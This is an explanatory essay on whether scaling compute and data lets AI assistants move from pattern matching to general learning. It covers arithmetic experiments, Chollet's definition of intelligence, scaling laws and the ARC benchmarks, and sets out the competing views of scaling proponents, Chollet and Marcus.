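# Whether more compute and data can turn pattern matching into general learning in AI assistants

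## What pattern matching and general learning mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks given in ordinary language. Today's assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which are neural networks (large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers) trained to predict text. For several years developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using larger networks, more training data and more computation while keeping the general training method the same. Some researchers expect further scaling to produce a system that can learn almost anything a person can. Others think scaling only enlarges a store of patterns, and a third group thinks these systems lack a way of learning that no amount of scaling will supply. Much of the disagreement is about what "pattern", "rule" and "learning" mean, and researchers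 do not always use these words in the same sense.

### From scripted commands to trained models

The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, worked largely from lists that people had written. To add a function, which Amazon calls a skill, to Alexa, a developer defined a set of "intents", each standing for one action, and supplied sample phrases for each. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) describes a number-guessing game in which the developer lists "is it", "how about" and "could be", each followed by a slot for a number, and any of these phrases triggers the guessing intent. *SkillScanner* (2023) explains that a reply close in meaning to the samples would also trigger the intent. But the list of actions was fixed, and the assistant could not carry out a request that no developer had foreseen, so developers had to add new actions by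 hand. According to *Just ASK* (2017), an account of Amazon's toolkit for outside developers, customers could use more than 25,000 Alexa skills by November 2017.

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini model would power the next version of Siri (Duffy, *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri*, 2026). Apple presented that version in June (Dotson, *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*, 2026).

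Developers do not write a list of intents for a language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* notes that models such as Claude acquire their own strategies during training, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Anyone with the file for an Alexa skill could see which phrases led to which action, but researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a language model's answer came from a stored example or a procedure.

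### How a language model learns and works

Training starts with pre-training. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network's forecasts reflect spelling, grammar, many facts and some arithmetic, since "36 + 59 =" usually comes before "95". The penalty depends only on the forecast, so a network that has memorized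 this sum and one that calculates it get the same penalty if they give "95" the same probability.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a program or a human rater scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now do this on large sets of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a test. The model no longer has a text to imitate, though the score usually depends on the result and gives little information about how the model reached it.

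After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user. What the user types goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. A model can improve at a task from material in that window, such as a few worked examples, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement ends with the session unless other software saves the text and supplies it again.

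Using a model also takes computation. Researchers use "compute" for the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, and "inference compute" for the part used to produce an answer. A common estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that writes out its working uses more compute than one that answers at once. For example, a model that must give a ten-digit sum immediately has to choose the first digit before it has written out any of the carries from the columns further right. If it first writes out the columns one by one, each step only requires adding single digits.

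### Three ways to add

Addition is a convenient example because we know the right procedure and can say exactly when a system has it. Suppose a system must add whole numbers after seeing a limited set of sums in training.

A system that adds numbers might use a stored table. When asked for 36 + 59, it finds the entry and returns 95. This is memorisation, which means storing particular training examples so that the system can reproduce them. The table gives the right answer for every sum it contains but can't answer any others. It also grows fast, from 10,000 entries for all pairs of whole numbers below 100 to a trillion for all pairs below a million.

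The system might instead have a rule of thumb that works near familiar sums. If it has stored 36 + 58 = 94 and 36 + 60 = 96 but not 36 + 59, it can choose the value halfway between them, 95. This is pattern matching, which means answering a new case by its similarity to cases seen in training. Later experimental work defines the term formally. The method can answer sums that aren't in the table, but only where there are close neighbours and where small changes in the question make small changes in the answer.

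Or it might have the full procedure, which is to add the digits column by column from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. This takes a table of a hundred one-digit sums and a carry rule, and it works for numbers of any length. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) contrasts a lookup table, which uses memory to save computation, with an addition circuit made of logic gates, which needs minimal storage and generalises indefinitely.

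Generalisation means being right on cases that were not in the training data. Pattern matching is one way to get that result, so the two are not opposites. Partly guessing the answer generalises to an unseen sum such as 36 + 59, but it fails on numbers far larger than any in training, where the full addition procedure still works. Success on new sums is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the procedure, unless those sums are also unlike the ones in training.

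Neural networks can acquire something close to the full procedure. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small language model on binary addition and multiplication. They chose binary because similar questions can have very different answers. For example, 0111 + 0000 gives 0111, but 0111 + 0001 gives 1000, so changing one digit in the question changes all four in the answer. Their model still got sums right outside its training data. Their evidence suggests that it converts the digits into an internal quantity, computes with that, and converts the result back. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and identified the algorithms it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that on a mixture of 80%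 subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied addition circuits for both operations.

Both groups trained networks only on arithmetic, so a general language model may learn something different. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied Gemma-2-2b, a small general model from Google, on sums of numbers up to just under a billion. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that does it well to have learned general rules, but they report that this one had not. The result covers one small model, now old, and is not direct evidence about current assistants. Together with the other two experiments, though, it suggests that knowing the kind of network is not enough to tell whether a model has learned general rules, and that researchers must examine each trained model, perhaps each skill, separately.

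### Why all three can exist in one network

A model can both memorise and reason, though people often argue as if it must do only one. Training reduces the model's prediction errors by whichever method works, and the easiest method differs from case to case. A sum that appears thousands of times in the training text is easy to memorise. Long sums hardly ever recur, so learning a rule improves predictions on them much more than memorising individual answers does.

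A model can combine retrieval and calculation in a single sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both results.

Researchers once expected that a network with room to store all its training examples would do so and then fail on new ones. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a 2017 experiment that contradicted this. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with random labels, which can only be memorised, and the networks fitted them perfectly. The same kind of network, trained with the real labels, did well on new cases. Room to store every example therefore does not prevent generalisation. However, the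 experiment compared separate training runs, so it does not show a single trained network both memorising and generalising.

In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce images or text by removing noise step by step. With few training examples, the models returned copies of them. As the training set grew, copies became rarer and new samples more common, and over a middle range a single model produced both. Wider networks needed more data before they shifted from copies to new samples, because they could store more. The finding shows that memorization and generalization can coexist in one model, but these models are mostly image generators, so it remains unclear how much the two coexist in a chat assistant.

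### General learning

None of the three ways of adding is yet general learning. A system with the full procedure can add, and may be able to do nothing else. General learning is the acquisition of new skills, across many kinds of task, from little experience. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the idea its most influential definition. In a 2019 paper on measuring intelligence, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system already has that bears on the task before it starts. Experience is the new relevant information that it receives along the way. If one leaves out the weightings, each task contributes roughly

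skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over the tasks in scope.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's full solution that is missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. Suppose a learner trains only on sums without carrying, such as 42 + 35, and is then tested on 47 + 35. The shortest program that fits the training sums adds each column separately, so it lacks the carrying step that the test requires. If the test contained only sums from training, the difficulty would be zero, and a perfect score would not show any generalisation.

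The division by priors and experience explains why high skill does not by itself prove general learning. A pocket calculator adds without error but learns nothing, because its engineers built in the whole skill. Extensive experience can also produce high skill without general learning. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of some 45,000 years of play, while the champions had played for a few years. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the site of the foundation that maintains Chollet's test, says that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill. There is similar doubt about an assistant that passes a law examination after training on more legal text than any lawyer could read. The pass may be real and useful, but it does not show how well the system would do in a field with far less text to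 train on. Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of it. The definition is also hard to apply exactly, because no general method can compute the shortest program for a task. Chollet's own test, a set of puzzles called ARC, approximates the definition by assuming only knowledge that people have from very early childhood.

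Language models are hard to place in Chollet's distinction between a system that learns and the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. A released model looks like a skill program because its weights are fixed, but in-context learning lets it pick up a task that its user has just invented, so it may also be a learner within a session.

### Three questions

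The gap between pattern matching and general learning thus divides into three questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. Does the model apply rules, or does it retrieve?
2. Can it learn an unfamiliar task in a session?
3. Does it keep what it learned?

An invented operation shows the difference between pattern matching and general learning. Suppose a user tells an assistant that 5 # 2 is 8, 4 # 9 is 14 and 7 # 3 is 11, then asks for 6 # 10. (The rule is to double the larger number and subtract the smaller, so the answer is 14.) A right answer is some evidence that the assistant has learned the operation in the session. Testing it on much larger numbers shows whether it has learned the rule or guessed from similarity to the examples. If the user asks again in a new conversation a month later, without examples, the answer gives some evidence of whether the assistant retained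 what it learned. Continual learning is lasting learning of this sort, added over time without the loss of earlier skills.

A system can pass on one question and fail on another. For example, a calculator applies a rule but cannot learn. Some people with amnesia can follow a new explanation but forget it by the next day.

"General understanding" will mean that an assistant can, over a wide range of tasks, use rules where similarity to past cases is no longer a guide, learn unfamiliar things from modest experience, and retain what it learns. This is close to the view of Freeborn, who treats understanding as a matter of degree and ascribes it to any system whose internal model captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions, though he holds that language models need separate treatment. It differs from the popular definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can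 automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize rejects that definition and instead sets the standard at matching the learning efficiency of humans. Each ability can be tested from outside, but the tests have no bearing on whether a system that had them all would also have any inner experience.

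## The case that scaling is enough

People who think scaling is enough argue that a neural network that learns by prediction and by trial and reward will pick up whatever abilities its data and tasks require, provided it is large enough and trains for long enough. In their view, the remaining work is mostly a matter of chips, money and engineering. They do not claim that today's assistants already have general understanding.

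### The bitter lesson

The view takes its motto from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises the essay's account of seventy years of AI research. Researchers kept building human knowledge of a task into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computers grew faster, more general methods of search and learning overtook those programs. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the hand-written intents of older voice assistants fit the pattern too. Because the essay argues from past cases, it supports betting on methods that improve with compute, but it cannot show that any particular method will lead to general learning. Sutton does not think the lesson favours language models.

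The history of neural networks was a second reason for optimism. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount that the basic algorithms existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when large datasets and graphics processors arrived. These two observations led to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that ability grows with the compute used to train a general learning algorithm.

Supporters of scaling also argue that learning to predict text can produce more than good predictions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, based this argument on compression. A network cannot store every sentence it might meet, so to predict well it has to find shorter descriptions of what produces the sentences, and the best such description is a model of the world that people are writing about. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a dialogue between an invented believer and an invented sceptic,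 uses *The Selfish Gene* as an example. The believer says that a model must grasp the gene-centred view of evolution to predict the book's next paragraph. The sceptic replies that the training procedure did the compressing. Einstein showed intelligence by discovering relativity, but being given the theory does not make someone else more intelligent. This is Chollet's distinction between a learner and its skill program, and the compression argument alone does not overcome the objection.

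### The laboratories' present bet

By 2026 the bet had moved from prediction towards practice, as Patel describes in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The laboratories use reinforcement learning to train models on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments. An environment is a simulated workplace with a scorer attached. For example, it might contain a software project with a missing feature, and a thousand copies of the model would each try to add the feature in their own identical copy of the project. The laboratories hope that this varied practice will produce general habits of problem-solving, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite mistakes and ambiguity, and that these habits will carry over to work for which nobody has built an environment. Patel doubts the bet, and gives an example of how capable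 such a model would have to be. If it were dropped into Texas politics in 1948, it should give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson could.

The move followed a disappointment with pre-training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 to a cool reception. GPT-5, released later that year, took less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). The article attributes the drop to OpenAI having too few chips for another hundredfold increase and to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The main one was reinforcement learning, which developers report also improves with scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a company's report on its own model, claims "long, log-linear performance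 improvement" from it. In a log-linear trend, each equal multiplication of effort adds about the same amount to the score, so the gains continue but each one takes several times as much effort as the last.

### The scaling law

The most exact evidence for scaling still comes from pre-training, where researchers can write down how fast the error falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

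L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the average penalty per token for the model's forecasts.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which of several natural words a writer will choose next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
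- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

The researchers estimated the five constants from the data and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to trade model size (N) against data (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised that ten times the compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which biased their advice towards large models trained briefly. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their formula that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters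 and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had lower loss on every set of text they compared and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

The exponent b determines how much data an improvement requires. To halve the data term, D must be multiplied by a number k for which k^b = 2, so k = 2^(1/b). With the published b of 0.28, k is about 12 (11.4 using the unrounded exponent, 0.2849). But the published exponent was off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit. They got b = 0.3658, which makes k about 6.7, or between 6.0 and 7.4 within one standard error. The original team confirmed that the discrepancy arose because its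 fitting software had stopped too early.

Halving the data term lowers the loss only slightly. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected fit gives 1.82 for E and about 0.08 for each of the other terms, so the loss is about 1.97. Training on 6.7 times as much text, about 9 trillion tokens, would halve the data term and lower the loss to 1.94. The probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise by about 4% in relative terms. Halving the data term again would take more than 60 trillion tokens, and that much text may not be available. Sceptics see steeply diminishing returns in these numbers. Believers answer that the average loss hides important gains, because most tokens are easy to predict and the abilities people care about affect only a few.

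It is well established that loss falls smoothly with scale, but the exact form of the law is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several collections of training runs. On one full collection, the two fit almost equally well, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. When the researchers fitted both to an L-shaped selection of those runs and extrapolated far beyond it, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times its rival's. A forecast many multiples beyond the data therefore depends on which formula one picks.

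### What size adds

The formula also implies that more data cannot always make up for a smaller network. If D becomes infinite, the data term vanishes but A/N^a remains. By the corrected fit, a model with one billion parameters would never get below a loss of about 2.17, however much text it was trained on, while Chinchilla reached 1.97 with a finite amount.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked which part of the data the smaller model misses. They first studied a simplified mathematical setting, then trained OLMo models, an open research family, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks into ordinary training text that would not otherwise contain them. One was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden ranking, and the other was modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Each task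 had 10,000 items, half of them kept back for testing, and the researchers varied how often the training items appeared, from about a thousand in every batch of text to one in every ten batches. (The paper gives Chinchilla's exponents as 0.46 and 0.51, which do not match the original 0.34 and 0.28, but the calculation above does not use the paper's figures.)

Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They also did well on the held-out items, so they had learned the structure of a task and not just its examples. The researchers traced the difference to interference. When a small model trains on an example of a rare task, its weights shift slightly in the right direction, but the common material then shifts the same weights in other directions before the task appears again. A larger model fits the common material well enough that it no longer causes large adjustments, so the small adjustments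 from the rare task can accumulate.

This bears on the claim that scaling only enlarges a store of patterns. In these experiments, retaining examples for longer allowed a model to find the rule behind them, so a larger store and better generalisation came together. But the largest network was small by current standards, and the researchers suggest that showing a model the task more often may be more efficient than building a bigger model. The experiments also covered only learning during training, so they leave open whether a large model learns faster when a user brings it something new.

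### From lower error to general ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that are often made together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law as training compute grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. The weak claim is testable, since the curve could flatten, and it has held up well so far. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the strong claim matters more, but that no result could disprove it as usually stated, because its proponents do not specify in advance which abilities will appear or when.

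Some abilities may also seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit sum and gets credit only if all ten digits are right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it scores about 11%. At 95% per digit it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss, found this effect in the arithmetic of the GPT models, where the apparent jump disappeared when partial credit was given. The models had still improved, but the suddenness of the improvement was not evidence of a new kind of ability.

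In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in unusually specific terms that error and ability are linked. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's internal record of how well its base models (models straight from pre-training) predict a set of OpenAI's own code that they did not see in training. The measure is perplexity. Log-perplexity is L, so perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The perplexities below are calculated from OpenAI's figures on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

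| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | a run of important new results |
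| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further abilities, not specified |

Pachocki argues that the fall of one number over several years underlies a remarkable range of abilities. Solutions to open mathematical problems are the best evidence for this, because the training text cannot have contained the answers, although it may have contained methods for reaching them.

However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the post, points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's assistants improved a great deal in that time, so nearly all of the gain must have come from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki concedes that written-out reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. Supporters of scaling can correctly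 reply that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute, but the formula for L does not cover these methods, so its precision does not extend to them.

Pre-training has since begun to improve again, starting with GPT-5.3 according to the commentary, and the striking mathematical results coincided with the lower scores. However, many other things were improving at the same time, and a correlation across one company's successive models cannot separate their effects. The commentary also relays doubts about the curve itself, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the scores, and because the set of unseen code is small. Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This outside comparison makes the measurement more credible,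 but it does not show what the score implies about general ability.

Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear near 0.70. A forecast that something important will happen at 0.70 could hardly turn out wrong, unlike a forecast that a model with that score will learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same weakness in the strong claim. There is also a simpler reason not to equate skill at prediction with general learning. The sceptic in Patel's 2023 dialogue observes that language models already predicted the next token better than people did, yet people were clearly the better general learners at the time.

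### Learning within a session

The most common objection to the scaling view is that its models learn inefficiently. Patel estimates that they are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, a rough figure for which he gives no calculation. He reports that believers in scaling reply that a model is trained once and then used in billions of sessions. If training took 30 trillion tokens and users later opened 30 billion sessions, that would be only a thousand training tokens per session. On this view, a model should be judged by how capable it is within a session and how quickly it learns there. Both have improved with more reinforcement learning, as anyone who uses these models for programming can see.

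Believers in scaling give the same reply about continual learning. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but if six months of documents, conversations and corrections fit into the context window, the assistant could draw on all of it without changing its weights. Context windows have grown considerably, and believers think a few more years of engineering might make them long enough.

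The reply answers the complaint about how much data training takes. It does less to show general learning, because Chollet's formula divides skill by the sum of priors and experience, and counting the trillions of training tokens as priors instead of experience leaves that sum unchanged. To make their case, supporters of scaling need examples of models quickly learning, within a session, tasks that training did little to prepare them for.

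The reply also assumes that skill at learning from short contexts transfers to long ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. Patel thinks this hints that practice on short tasks does not automatically prepare a model for long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. An assistant that learned a job from six months of material in its context window would depend on that transfer.

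## The case that scaling only adds stored patterns

Supporters of scaling expect practice on millions of tasks to carry over to work that no model has practised. A second group of researchers expects it to carry over only to similar work. They agree that larger models can do more, but they think each gain comes from examples and reaches about as far as the examples do. Their argument has four premises:

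1. Training rewards a model for fitting its data and for nothing else.
2. A model can do a task that has many close examples in its data without learning anything new.
3. The world keeps producing cases that have no close examples.
4. A model that has only fitted its data fails on those cases.

Proponents conclude that more data extends what a model can do but doesn't change its ability to learn. The first three premises could all be true of a model that handles new cases well, so the conclusion depends on the fourth. François Chollet relies mainly on premises 2 and 3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, relies on premise 4.

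### What fitting the data leaves open

Premise 1 comes close to describing how training works, since the penalty or reward depends only on the text and tasks supplied. A small example shows why critics think this matters. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, and every number in training is even and so ends in 0. Copying every digit fits this data perfectly, but so does copying all but the last digit and then writing 0, so both rules receive the same penalty. Given 1101, however, the first rule returns 1101 and the second returns 1100. Adding odd numbers to the training set fixes this, but critics would say it only shifts the problem, because some other feature will be constant in the larger set.

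A penalty that does not distinguish rules from stored examples can still lead a network to learn rules, if a rule is the easiest way to fit varied data. The larger models that Huang and colleagues trained got rare tasks right on items held back from training, which stored examples alone cannot explain. So premise 1 is true but gives the conclusion little support.

### Skill bought with data

Chollet wrote in February 2024, in a statement collected on Simon Willison's weblog, that language models are "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". He said that they work by memorisation and interpolation, a form of pattern matching. In 2023 he had compared a model to a database that holds millions of small programs as well as text, with the prompt as a search query. In this comparison, a request to rephrase a text in a certain poet's style retrieves one program, and a slightly different wording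 retrieves a neighbour that behaves almost the same way.

On this account, developers can increase a model's skill by adding examples, and at the extreme, a lookup table with every answer would have perfect skill without learning anything. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. His main evidence was that models as large as GPT-4.5 still solved only about 10% of his first set of ARC puzzles, on which people score above 95%.

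The word "close" makes premise 2 hard to test. People outside the laboratories usually cannot search the training data, so when a model does something surprising, a critic can always suppose that the data contained something similar. This is harder to suppose when a model helps solve an open mathematical problem. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof is correct, a stored answer cannot explain it. Chollet could still say that the model combined stored methods, in a field where developers can generate large amounts of checkable practice. The result would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that models only store answers, but much weaker evidence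 against the claim that they only store methods.

Premise 3 faces a similar difficulty. Many new cases are new arrangements of familiar parts. An accountant's new client, for example, may have a mix of taxes that no earlier client had, though each tax is ordinary. A model that has the parts and can combine them does not need a close example of the whole. Chollet agrees that combination is important, and his second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, tests it. In 2025 the leading models scored between 0 and 2% on it, as The Decoder reported. By December top scores had reached 40 to 50%, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Chollet says that the laboratories had targeted the test directly, which would make the rise another case of skill gained by training for the test. But if practice on some combinations produces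 success on others, the models have learned something about how to combine parts.

### Failure outside the training range

In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, Marcus made the more direct claim that these systems "can often have problems" with material unlike their training, as he had written in 1998. His examples included image systems that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three.

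The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, replied to earlier lists of this kind that later models soon fixed most of the flaws on them. Marcus conceded that models had probably become more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both men can be right, since a flaw would disappear from the next model whether training had filled a gap or the model had become better at handling new cases. No one can tell which happened from a list of errors without also measuring how far each case lies from the training data.

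A test at Duke University came closer to doing so. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, played two games from ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's third test, using a harness, which is software that feeds a model input and carries out its actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game for which people had tailored the harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Premise 4 predicts this pattern. However, much of the skill that failed to transfer was in software written by people, so the result is weaker evidence about what the model itself had learned.

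Marcus's second argument is about the scaling trend itself. In the same lecture, he said that scaling laws are not properties of the universe: "They're empirical observations, like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." (Moore's Law was the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) He is right that scaling laws are empirical, and the rival formulas fitted to the same training runs show how uncertain a long extrapolation is. But the trend could end or continue whether models learn rules or only store patterns. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

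### How the critics have moved

Chollet first changed his position in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of steps, each a small program made for the task, and that some kind of evaluator guides the search. In January 2025 he wrote that passing the test meant "non-zero fluid intelligence", or some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He added that passing showed little about how intelligent the system was, but he no longer claimed that such systems only retrieve stored patterns.

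Chollet still makes that claim about pre-training. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, he wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). He credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, a group of methods by which a model adjusts itself to a problem while working on it. This narrower claim fits the contrast between GPT-4.5 and o3, and it shifts the dispute to how to interpret o3's success. Supporters of scaling count it as a success for scaling, because o3's long reasoning also uses compute, while Chollet credits a new method.

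GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shifted Chollet's view further. It solved nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game when it ran with OpenAI's memory features, but scored 62.7% with the test's standard software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization". ARC Prize does not call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Chollet's own reaction is available only second-hand. In a Hacker News discussion opened by intenex, a commenter quotes him as writing that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would challenge views people had formed from using earlier models.

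Marcus has conceded less. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that by December 2025 he was describing language models in those terms. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that several reports suggested a "genuine advance". He also claimed vindication, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and the rules that govern them, and ARC Prize had found Astra writing such descriptions in its notes. In one game, the notes listed which mechanism each control changed and the order in which to use the controls.

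If OpenAI built in a separate component for handling symbols, this ability supports Marcus's view that networks need one. If a network instead learned to write the notation through ordinary training and practice, then scaling, or something close to it, produced what he thought it could not. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models, which fits gradual learning somewhat better than a new component but does not rule one out.

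Marcus's later comments concern other questions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In November, Marcus's *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) argued that models may not become reliable fast enough to justify the trillions invested in them. That could be true of a system that learns as well as a person but costs too much to run, so it does not support premise 4.

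### Which predictions failed

ARC Prize itself reports the clearest failed prediction. Before it released ARC-AGI-3, it expected an AI that solved the games to still need many more actions than a person, because the AI would have to explore more. Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This matters more than a high score because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the player needed, and experience is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The count leaves out any practice on similar games that Astra had in training. Chollet also wrongly predicted in February 2026 that the test would last about a year; it lasted about six months after its release.

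Other predictions came true, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. In December 2024 Chollet suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 1 to 2%, but other models did far better within the year. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint and later called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025). Many users agreed. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it, so its reception is weak evidence of what more compute would have done.

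Marcus also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, at 10:1 odds, on ten tasks that Marcus thinks AI will not master soon. They took the criteria from two of Marcus's earlier essays. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had succeeded at any of the ten. The bet has the merit of fixing the tasks in advance. But Forrester objects that several of them require something closer to superintelligence than to general intelligence, and a system could fail those while learning new things as readily as most people do.

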